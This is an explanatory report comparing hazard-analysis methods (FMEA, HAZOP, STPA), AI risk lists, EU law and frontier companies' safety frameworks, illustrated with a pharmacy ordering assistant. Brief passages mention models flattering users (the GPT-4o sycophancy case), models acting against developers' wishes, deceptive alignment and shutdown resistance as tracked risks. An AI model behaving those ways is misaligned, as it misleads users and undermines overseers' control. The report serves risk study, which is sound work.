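Shebl and colleagues describe further problems, drawing on earlier criticism by the engineer Bowles. Only 120 different numbers between 1 and 1,000 are possible, so 88% of the scale is empty. The two highest possible numbers are 900 and 1,000, which makes the difference between them look enormous. Many different sets of scores also give the same number. For example, 24 combinations give 60, and the risks behind them may have little in common.

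Small changes in a score also have uneven effects. A failure with scores of 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection has a risk priority number of 192, as does a failure with a severity of 8, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 8. If the severity of each rises by one point, the mild failure's number rises to 256 and the serious one's to only 216.

Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* reports that two car industry groups, one American and one German, dropped the risk priority number from their joint FMEA handbook in April 2019. They replaced it with a table that assigns one of three priority levels to each combination of scores and gives the most weight to severity. A small AI team could get much of the same benefit by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other scores.

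A table cannot correct bad estimates, though. To score occurrence, people have to judge how often a failure happens, and the availability heuristic can distort that judgment. Two English hospital teams had analysed the use of two antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared their scores with the hospitals' incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen again at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have been closer to the truth, since staff do not report everything. But both teams left out missed doses, which were common in the reports and which the HAZOP guide word "no" would have suggested.

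### STPA: losses, control and feedback

A system can cause harm even when all of its components work as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices in the parked cars. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the device would probably have looked for ways it could fail to stop a thief, not for problems it could cause while working as designed.

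STPA is a four-step analysis that treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists the causes it can help anticipate, including flawed assumptions, missing design requirements, interactions between systems, and human and software errors.

The pharmacy team first names the losses, meaning anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. These might include injury to a customer, exposure of private health information, and harm to pharmacists from overwork. The team then names the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas use "hazard" more narrowly than this reference does, for a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "A customer receives a medicine that no doctor currently prescribes for them" is a hazard in this sense, but "the record lookup fails" is not, because it describes a component.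 Leveson and Thomas recommend naming about seven to ten hazards at most at this stage, because naming detailed causes too early makes other causes easier to overlook.

The team maps every person, organisation or machine that gives instructions, what each one controls, and what feedback it gets about the results. Engineers draw this as a diagram with the highest authority at the top, but a table can show the same information.

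| Controller | Instructions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Start, change or stop a medicine | What the patient reports at appointments |
| Assistant | Place a repeat order | The prescription record; confirmation from the order system |
| Pharmacist | Approve or reject an order | An order screen, which shows the prescription record |
| Product manager | Change the assistant's settings or switch off ordering | Order totals, complaints and filter counts |

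**Test each instruction.** The team checks four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe. For "place a repeat order", it might write:

| Kind of unsafe instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not place an order when the customer has nearly run out |
| Wrongly given | It orders a medicine that the doctor has stopped |
| Wrong time or order | It places the order before the doctor's new dose reaches the record |
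| Wrong duration | It leaves automatic repeat orders on after the treatment ends |

The last kind applies only to instructions that continue over time, such as an automatic repeat, and not to a single order. Each entry also has to give the circumstances in which the order is dangerous, because an instruction that was always dangerous would not have been included in the design.

Finally, the team writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe instruction could come about. Every controller acts on a picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. This picture consists of a person's beliefs or the data a machine uses. Many scenarios start when it is wrong.

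Suppose a doctor stops a customer's blood pressure tablets on Monday because of a new kidney problem. The surgery sends its changes to the pharmacy every Friday. On Tuesday, the customer asks the assistant for "my usual tablets". The assistant finds the tablets in the record and orders them. The pharmacist approves the order because it matches the record. On Wednesday, the customer opens the package, assumes the doctor changed her mind, and takes the tablets.

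Every component worked as intended. The surgery sent its changes on schedule, the lookup returned the right record, the order matched it, and the pharmacist checked the order against the screen. The harm comes from the delay between the doctor's decision and the record's update, combined with a design that treats the record as current.

The control table also shows that the pharmacist's approval offers little protection against this hazard if the pharmacist sees only the same outdated record as the assistant. The pharmacist needs separate information, such as a message from the surgery on the day a doctor stops a medicine. Uber's managers similarly lacked feedback because they rarely checked the video of their operators.

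### What each method finds at the pharmacy

The three analyses overlap, but they do not find the same things.

| Hazard | HAZOP | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant confuses two similar names | "Other than" with the medicine's name | A failure of the language model | An order wrongly given |
| It sends an order twice | "More" with the number of orders | A failure of the order system | An order wrongly given |
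| It reorders a stopped medicine | Only if the team chooses record updates as a parameter | Only if the team counts an outdated record as a failure | An order wrongly given while everything works |
| The pharmacist's check relies on the same record | Unlikely | Unlikely | Visible in the pharmacist's feedback |
| It gives worse answers in a customer's second language | Only if language is a parameter | Only if the team lists it as a failure mode | Only if unequal service is a listed loss |
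| It leaves pharmacists with only the difficult cases | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if harm to staff is a listed loss |

This comparison shows that a HAZOP depends on good parameters, an FMEA on a good list of components, and STPA on a good list of losses. The dispute over what counts as harm therefore affects STPA from the first step. The comparison cannot show which method is best, because anyone who already knows about the stopped medicine can find a place for it in all three tables. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found everything the older methods found and more in all the comparisons they mention, but they developed STPA.

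The STPA control table has eight instructions if "start", "change" and "stop" count separately, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 questions, compared with 108 for the HAZOP. But writing scenarios takes much longer than filling in a cell. A team with only a few days might use STPA on the whole ordering process, then apply the HAZOP guide words to the one or two steps that look most dangerous. FMEA is more useful once the team knows which components it will use, and its table can guide maintenance after launch.

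### Researchers' trials on AI systems

Researchers have tried STPA on several AI systems. The most detailed study, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), analyses three. Two were medical systems still in development. One, in the Netherlands, warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other, in Canada, adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each dose. For the third, the study looked at how artists use text-to-image generators to plan videos.

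For each system, the researchers drew separate control diagrams for parts of its development and use, nine in all. They gathered information from developers and published work, and for the image generators they also interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

They found three main kinds of unsafe instruction. The first came from malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. The second came from bad design decisions or misuse. For example, the people preparing data for the sepsis warning might include a measurement that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The system could then look accurate in tests but add little to what doctors already suspected. The third came from poor communication, such as developers who receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before a launch.

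Missing feedback between teams was a cause in all three cases. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier and have no regular way to tell that group about problems. In the analysis of image generators, a responsible AI specialist set safety requirements for the training data, and a product manager passed them on to the data scientists. The specialist got no feedback from the data scientists, so a dataset that broke the requirements could go into training without anyone noticing. A test of the finished model might reveal harmful images, but it would not reveal the missing feedback.

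These findings are plausible, and the researchers checked them with experts and against published work. But they did not compare STPA with a simpler method on the same systems, or check whether the scenarios later happened.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified form of STPA to a product that looks harmless, using a language model to help fill in the tables. The product was modelled on a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails, built from written instructions and a connection to a trail database. They considered people well beyond the users, including trail managers and local businesses.

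One of the hazards was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards on their list without a systematic analysis. That is hard to verify afterwards, and an experienced hiker might have quickly thought of bad weather. Their analysis of safeguards is more persuasive. They had designed a dashboard to monitor the assistant, then tested the design with a checklist of unsafe instructions. Nothing in the design ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard, notice a problem or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false ones and a person to check in with the operator every month.

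Two studies apply STPA to AI agents that work inside the companies that develop them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) concludes that STPA can identify causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius had no unstructured analysis of the same system for comparison, so he could not confirm that one would miss these causes.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that they constructed from public documents. They found that outsiders often cannot tell from companies' published frameworks who is responsible for certain decisions or what feedback those people receive. The companies may have filled these gaps internally. The researchers conclude that AI companies should analyse the whole system around a model as well as testing the model, and keep checking that their safeguards work.

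### Why few AI teams use them

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people whose work involved the risks of AI or other complex systems. All eight thought considering hazards was important, but only one described a formal, tracked process at their company. Teams mostly used formal methods in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, where they had to comply with standards.

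Some of the obstacles were practical. One interviewee had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that as soon as a team finishes reviewing a system, it has to start again. Most interviewees tracked hazards in spreadsheets.

Incentives were another obstacle. Some organisations had discouraged people from looking for hazards, because a company is easier to blame for harm if it has already written down the danger. In one team, colleagues usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although designers often know most about how customers behave. One company instead rewarded foresight by paying employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened, but it paid nothing for warnings that led someone to prevent the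 failure.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this was. The researchers approached 37 people and suspect that some were reluctant because admitting knowledge of a risk can create legal liability.

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed a larger group of 30 specialists in AI ethics and risk at six companies. The specialists thought that FMEA and STPA would give their work a useful structure, but many doubted that their companies would adopt the methods. Product teams get credit for launches, so few people support a method that delays one. One product manager said that "you would need to hire an entirely new type of person". Several specialists wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it. None of them carried out a full analysis, so their answers were first reactions to a description of the methods.

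Later evidence suggests adoption was still limited in 2025. Hong and colleagues write that developers rarely use FMEA or STPA outside fields such as aviation and self-driving cars. Mylius found that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. A company might use such a method without publishing it.

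The cost can be reasonable for a valuable system. Mylius cites a trial in which two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google reported that earlier fixes to the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This was Google's own estimate about past incidents, and the trial concerned reliability, not harm to people. Two part-time engineers are a small expense for a company with millions of customers, though not for a start-up with five employees.

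### Where the methods break down

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary of an analysis around the things that designers can control. The operators of a nuclear plant, for instance, can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind. At the pharmacy, following this advice could lead a team to miss the most important hazard. Because the doctor's surgery belongs to someone else, the team might leave it outside the boundary, take the record as given and not examine the weekly update. Including everyone is not a good solution either. Hong and colleagues considered 20 groups of people for their trail assistant and ended up with 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Some were far-fetched, and others were missing features, such as poor personalisation, that few people would call dangerous.

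Boundaries are even harder to draw inside the model itself. FMEA and STPA both require the analyst to say which part does what, but a language model has no separate component for drug names or doses. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore". Developers can choose the training data and tests and limit what the model can order, but they do not directly control what it learns. The methods therefore work best on the system around a model, with the model treated as one unreliable part.

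The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal, because the method at least makes the analysts' judgements visible to others. But it is still a serious limit for a team that wants to find hazards it would otherwise overlook. The empty cell for "late" prompts people to think about lateness, but they fill it with causes they already know. An engineer might think of a slow server, while a pharmacist might think of a doctor's letter that arrives after the weekend.

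A completed table can also give false confidence, as the pruned fault trees did. A HAZOP table with a hundred filled cells looks more complete than a diagram with four branches. In their case studies, Rismani and colleagues warn that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design. They also note that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out much of how people behave, such as how they influence each other or make decisions together.

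Time is a particular problem for AI products because they change often. A chemical plant may run for years with the same pipes, but the pharmacy's supplier might release a new model every few months, and the product manager can change the assistant's instructions in an afternoon. Each change could make part of the analysis wrong. If the team has recorded which instructions and feedback each scenario depends on, it needs to review only the scenarios that a change affects. After a model change, for example, it would recheck the scenario about confused drug names but not the one about the surgery's weekly update, which would be just as dangerous as before.

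None of these methods can determine whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people's gender. FMEA or STPA might make the software slightly safer, but would not address the objection that nobody should automate gender classification.

The most serious difficulty is with products that people can use for almost anything. The specialists whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed questioned how FMEA or STPA would work for a language model or image generator with no defined application. An analyst has to know who will use a system, where and for what. This is known for the pharmacy's ordering service, but only partly for its question-answering service, because customers can type whatever they like.

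STPA can still help with the answers if the team treats advice as an instruction that a customer may follow. "Not given" then covers the filter blocking a question from a parent whose child has swallowed tablets. "Wrongly given" covers an adult dose recommended for a child. "Wrong time" covers a warning about alcohol that comes after the customer has said goodnight. But the team can't work out from the four kinds of unsafe instruction which subjects customers will ask about. If it thinks only of doses and side effects, it will check only those, so it needs a list of subjects from another source.

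## Fixed lists in taxonomies, laws and company frameworks

Standards bodies, researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have all published lists of AI risks, and a team can use one to find kinds of risk it would not have thought of. The team goes through the categories and, for each one that could apply to its product, adds a specific hazard to its own list. It briefly records why it ruled out the others so that colleagues can recheck those decisions when the product changes.

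A list helps people identify dangers because they only have to recognise them instead of recalling them from memory. Gao and colleagues found signs of this difference between recognition and recall when they asked developers about malicious use. An engineer at the pharmacy chain who would never have thought of emotional dependence can still say whether lonely customers might come to rely on the assistant.

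The same list may make the hazards it omits seem negligible. This is an inference from the fault-tree experiments, in which people gave too little weight to missing causes of car trouble. Those experiments did not study teams that use AI risk lists. The effect is most likely when a team copies the published categories straight into its test plan. A team might protect itself by writing down the hazards it can think of before opening the published list, but the experiments did not test that.

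### Three public lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a voluntary supplement to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. The pharmacy team could turn each risk into a question, as in these invented examples.

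| NIST category | Question for the pharmacy team |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Could the assistant explain how to make a poison from medicines on sale? |
| Confabulation | Could it confidently state a dose that it made up? |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Could it encourage a customer to self-harm? |
| Data privacy | Could it show one customer's prescriptions to another? |
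| Environmental impacts | How much energy does a conversation use? |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Does it give worse answers in a customer's second language? |
| Human-AI configuration | Could customers trust it more than the pharmacist? |
| Information integrity | Could someone use it to write convincing false health claims? |
| Information security | Could an attacker make it place orders? |
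| Intellectual property | Could it copy pages from a drug reference book? |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Could it produce sexual content? |
| Value chain and component integration | Could a supplier's new model or faulty data cause errors? |

Several of these questions would be new to a team whose safety goal covers only toxic language and dangerous instructions. The last one might even lead the team to the stopped medicine, if someone counts the doctor's surgery as a supplier of data. But the profile covers what an assistant writes better than what the assistant does. According to *NIST AI 600-1*, a reference page about the profile, the profile does not cover AI agents, and NIST has not updated it since 2024.

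The MIT AI Risk Repository is much larger. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI risk repository* that people often use one word for different AI risks and different words for the same risk. They therefore collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and sorted them under common headings. The headings are the seven categories that Rao and colleagues used for model cards, divided into 24 subdomains such as "False or misleading information". A second classification covers how, when and why each risk arises, including whether a person or an AI system causes it and whether it arises before or after release.

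Reading every entry would take almost 29 hours at one minute each. A team could instead spend five minutes discussing each of the 24 subdomains, which would take two hours, and then read only the entries under the subdomains that seem relevant.

The MIT AI Risk Repository (2025) has grown quickly, but its categories have hardly changed. Its December 2024 version had 23 subdomains, one fewer than now, although Rao and colleagues had worked with just 967 risks. The categories may be close to complete, or broad enough to fit almost any risk. Either way, the repository draws on published frameworks, so it will lack any hazard that none of them mentions.

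AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, has a different purpose. It compares the safety of general chat models by sending them prompts and checking the replies for content in 12 hazard categories, which MLCommons divides into three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
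- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, for example about health, money or the law.

Contextual hazards depend on the product. Health advice would be out of place in a shopping assistant, but giving it is the purpose of the pharmacy's assistant. The benchmark also supports only single-turn conversations, so each test ends after the model answers one message. It cannot detect a problem that develops over a long conversation, or a wrong order that the assistant places after a polite reply. The pharmacy team could still use the 12 categories and write its own longer tests.

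### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that a system can pose to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended. Providers must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and any risks that appear in monitoring data after release. They must repeat this work throughout the system's life.

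The article names the interests to protect but doesn't list hazards, so a provider cannot comply just by checking 12 categories. Published lists may still affect what counts as "reasonably foreseeable", because a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a risk described in a well-known government document. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information.

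The Act uses a fixed list, Annex III, to decide which systems are high-risk. The list includes software that sorts job applications. It does not clearly include the pharmacy assistant, which could still be high-risk under separate rules if it legally counted as a medical device that needs outside approval.

Providers do not have to comply with Article 9 yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a few days beforehand. It will now apply to these systems from December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It will apply to high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover from August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted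 companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first.

A separate set of duties applies to the companies that make general-purpose models. They can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's requirements. For the most capable models, the Code names four systemic risks that a developer must always assess:

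- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code also requires developers to search for systemic risks beyond the four it names. A developer must compile possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what it knows about its own model, similar models and past incidents, and then decide which are systemic. This goes further than a warning that a list may be incomplete, which did little to help the students in the fault-tree experiment. But the developer judges its own search, so a company that searches half-heartedly could still end up with only the four named risks.

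The Code has already influenced companies' written frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California law. The announcement says the framework covers areas "including" the Code's four risks, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's own search added any others. One of the four, harmful manipulation, resembles a category that OpenAI had dropped from its main safety framework a year earlier.

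### What the frontier companies track

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a framework for the most severe risks from their most capable models. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities and sets thresholds for them, and a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The companies' lists are much shorter than NIST's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The company was still applying it in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. The table compares the framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April, which also covers Google DeepMind's models.

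| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold, as part of automated research in key fields | Tracked |
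| Models that act against their developers' wishes | Under research | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Tracked |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Tracked |

A company can address a risk without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI, for example, forbids people to use its products for political manipulation, and Anthropic has a usage policy and a research programme on effects on society. But the differences between the lists show that they partly reflect each company's judgement. The three companies have similar products and access to the same research, yet of the risks in the table, they agree only on chemical and biological weapons and on automated AI research.

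OpenAI has the most explicit test for adding a category. A capability must create a risk that meets all five of its criteria. These criteria exclude harms like sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does sycophancy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path to severe harm | Arguably |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, since a test can score flattery more easily than the damage it does |
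| Severe | Thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Doubtful |
| Net new | Not possible in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Arguably, since nobody could flatter hundreds of millions of people individually |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Probably not |

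The last criterion rules out many slow harms that someone could still correct. This makes sense for stopping a catastrophe before a release, because the company can fix other problems later. It works less well for harms that build up unnoticed, because the company may not start fixing them until many people have suffered. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

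Google's process is less specific. The company draws on internal taxonomies, its own experts and outside research to consider a wide range of risks, then picks the areas where severe or significant harm seems most likely. This process can add categories. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported in September that Google had added harmful manipulation, its term for the risk that someone could misuse a very persuasive model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic reserves its policy for catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it will keep updating the policy as it learns more.

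### The companies' reasons for short lists

All three companies argue that the most severe risks deserve the most attention. OpenAI says its high bar ensures that these risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) describes addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Anthropic says its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

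Each extra category could also delay training and require more computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response in August to early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold, together with a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company could not react this strongly to every risk in the MIT repository.

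Even within a tracked category, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now says it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

The companies also say other policies deal with the risks their frameworks leave out. This arrangement is reasonable only if those policies can also stop a launch. OpenAI's written standard against sycophancy did not stop the release of the GPT-4o update. Moving a risk out of the main framework can therefore weaken the protection against it, even when another document mentions it.

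Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and release. Google's reason is that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe or significant harm. Google's other safety practices still apply, but this reasoning holds only if the thresholds cover every important route to such harm.

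### Would any list have prompted a test for sycophancy?

One way to compare the lists is to take the GPT-4o update as a test case and check whether the version of each list in force before April 2025 had an entry that would have led a team to test for sycophancy. Article 9 did not yet apply and the Code of Practice was unfinished, so this comparison excludes both.

The other lists existed in some form. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) dates that version to February. OpenAI was using its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on March 31. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, summarises Google's list at the time as misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to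 share its developers' goals. The NIST wording comes from *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), a set of research notes that quotes the profile.

| List | Closest entry before April 2025 | Would it have prompted a test for sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | Human-AI configuration, including "overreliance on, or emotional entanglement with GAI systems" | Possibly |
| MIT repository | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | Possibly |
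| AILuminate | Specialised advice | No |
| OpenAI | Persuasion, or "convincing people to change their beliefs" | No |
| Anthropic | None close; the thresholds concerned weapons and automated AI research | No |
| Google | Deceptive alignment | No |

The NIST and MIT entries describe a harm that sycophancy can cause, but neither mentions sycophancy itself. A team that asked why users might rely too much on a chatbot could have thought of flattery, but it could also have tested only whether the chatbot claims to be human, or whether people accept its wrong answers, and considered the category covered.

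OpenAI's persuasion category concerns models that change people's minds. A sycophantic model mostly tells people they are already right, so it might score low on a persuasion test and still do harm. AILuminate's health prompts might have caught some dangerous advice, but the benchmark would not have shown that the model gave it to please the user.

OpenAI replaced its beta framework on April 15, 2025, nine days before it began releasing the update. The new version had no persuasion category. It also applied to minor updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so a change that mainly affected the model's personality would probably not have triggered a review under the framework.

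Hindsight makes these verdicts less reliable. Anyone who knows what went wrong with GPT-4o can easily connect "overreliance" to sycophancy, but a team in March 2025 would have had to make that connection without this knowledge. The result also depends on how strict the test is. None of these headings passes if an entry has to name flattery or excessive agreement, but two pass if it only has to name a possible consequence. A very generous reader could also count persuasion, since a flattering model may encourage people to act on beliefs they already hold.

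The result also depends on which harm is chosen. All three company frameworks would easily have prompted a test for help with biological weapons, while the MIT heading "Overreliance and unsafe use" would not have. The exercise shows a gap that matters to a team building a consumer chatbot, but it is not a basis for ranking the lists in general.

In a fairer test, researchers would give the old lists to teams who had never heard of the GPT-4o update, ask them to plan tests for a change to a chatbot's personality, and count how many planned to test for flattery. Other teams would do the same task without a list. The researchers would also need to include several harms the lists do not mention, to see whether teams with a list missed more of these than teams without one.

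## Language models and outside participants as sources of hazards

A published taxonomy gives every team the same headings, so someone still has to work out what each heading means for a particular product. A language model can do some of this from a short description of the product. People outside the team, such as customers and pharmacists, can also do some of it, and they may know things that no description includes.

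### From a product description to a list of harms

Buçinca and colleagues published AHA!, an early tool of this kind, in 2023. The user described a situation in which someone might use an AI system, and a language model generated short stories about the people the system's mistakes could hurt. The developers evaluated AHA! by interviewing researchers who work on responsible AI.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built on this idea in *FARSIGHT*. They wanted to reach people who were in the middle of writing a prompt, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. They consulted ten Google employees about the design. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about harm when writing prompts.

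Suppose the pharmacy team writes a prompt telling a model to answer questions about medicines and reorder prescriptions. Farsight compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and displays a symbol showing how many are similar. A sidebar lists the closest reports and some possible uses of the product, including misuses. If the team wants to go further, it opens a diagram that grows in four steps (the pharmacy entries are invented):

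1. The model summarises the product, and the team corrects the summary.
2. The model suggests uses, such as a care worker ordering for forty residents.
3. For each use, it suggests people who could be affected, such as the residents and their relatives.
4. For each of these people, it suggests harms, such as a resident receiving a neighbour's tablets.

The team can edit or delete any entry, ask for new suggestions based on the edited version, rate the severity of each harm, and export the result. The symbol is a rougher guide than the diagram because it depends on resemblance to past news. A dangerous product that resembles nothing in the news would get a neutral symbol.

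### How many hazards people find

A tool could increase the number of hazards on a list, their variety, or their later relevance. Later relevance means how many of the hazards go on to cause harm, or would do so without a safeguard. Ten new entries about wrong doses of ten different medicines would lengthen the pharmacy's list but add little variety. Ten entries on different subjects would add variety but might all describe things that never happen. Most researchers have measured the number of hazards, and some have measured variety. None of the experiments described below followed a product after launch to measure later relevance.

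Wang and colleagues tested whether Farsight helps people think of harms after they stop using it. They recruited 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes working without help to list possible harms from an email summariser. They then used one of three tools to list harms from software that detects toxic text. Finally, they had another ten minutes to list harms from an article summariser, again without help.

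Fourteen people used the full Farsight, and fourteen used Farsight Lite, which has the symbol and sidebar but not the diagram. The other fourteen used a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with a published taxonomy. Between the first task and the last, the average number of harms people listed unaided rose by 2.42 with the full Farsight and 3.00 with Farsight Lite, and fell by 0.14 with the guide.

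The guide group had just as much practice, so practice alone probably does not explain the gains. But three people in that group listed noticeably fewer harms the second time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide had tired them. The last task came right after participants used the tool and involved a product much like the first one, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain lasts or carries over to a very different product. The Lite group gained more than the full Farsight group, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that the full version was more effective on all measures.

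People also listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This count included the model's suggestions that they kept, so it measures the combined performance of the person and the tool.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied groups instead of individuals. They ran ten workshops with 54 people in total. Six groups considered a companionship chatbot, and four considered a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the groups had an AI tool beside their online whiteboard. On request, the tool gave hints, refined ideas, clustered notes and found related incidents.

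| Product | AI tool | Benefits | Risks | Ways to reduce risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Yes | 68 | 96 | 78 |
| Companion chatbot | No | 29 | 80 | 54 |
| Kidney allocation | Yes | 33 | 46 | 59 |
| Kidney allocation | No | 27 | 42 | 29 |

Govers and colleagues report that groups with AI produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot, but most of the extra ideas were benefits or ways to reduce risks. The number of risks, the relevant measure for a hazard list, rose by only 20%. For kidney allocation, groups with AI produced 41% more ideas but only 10% more risks, according to the published counts. In the study's text, however, the increase in ideas is 22%.

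Even these modest gains are uncertain. The ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, brainstorming method and AI help, so each combination apparently had just one group. The chatbot groups with AI help listed about five more risks each than those without it, and one talkative group could account for much of the difference.

After the workshop, people in groups that used the AI tool were also less anxious about being responsible for the chatbot, more confident about assessing its risks, and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. They had listed more ways to reduce its risks, so they may have had good reason to feel better, but a manager should not treat a team's relief as evidence that the product is safe.

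### Variety for one person and for a group

A language model learns from existing text, so it may mostly suggest the harms that people already write about. Retrieving records of past incidents does not solve this problem, because most of those records come from news reports.

Govers and colleagues found some support for this concern. Raters judged the risks from groups with AI to be no more novel than those from groups without it. The AI's suggestions were mostly about what the model could do wrong, while people thought of more systemic and long-term effects. But a common hazard can still be new to a particular team. Farsight sometimes suggested that employers might use the toxic-text detector to screen job applicants. Most participants had not expected that use, and one then thought of how it could undermine a company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

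Farsight also changed how people looked for hazards. Before using a tool, most participants started from ways the software could fail, much as in FMEA. Afterwards, more of them started from who might use the product and what for. Those who had used the full version of Farsight were especially likely to consider people who never use the product, and harms that lead to further harms. This is better evidence of variety than a higher count of hazards, because it shows people considering things they hadn't before.

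Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, measured variety more directly. They asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping assistant, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half the students had the AI help first. One AI component suggested messages that might make the assistant fail, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report.

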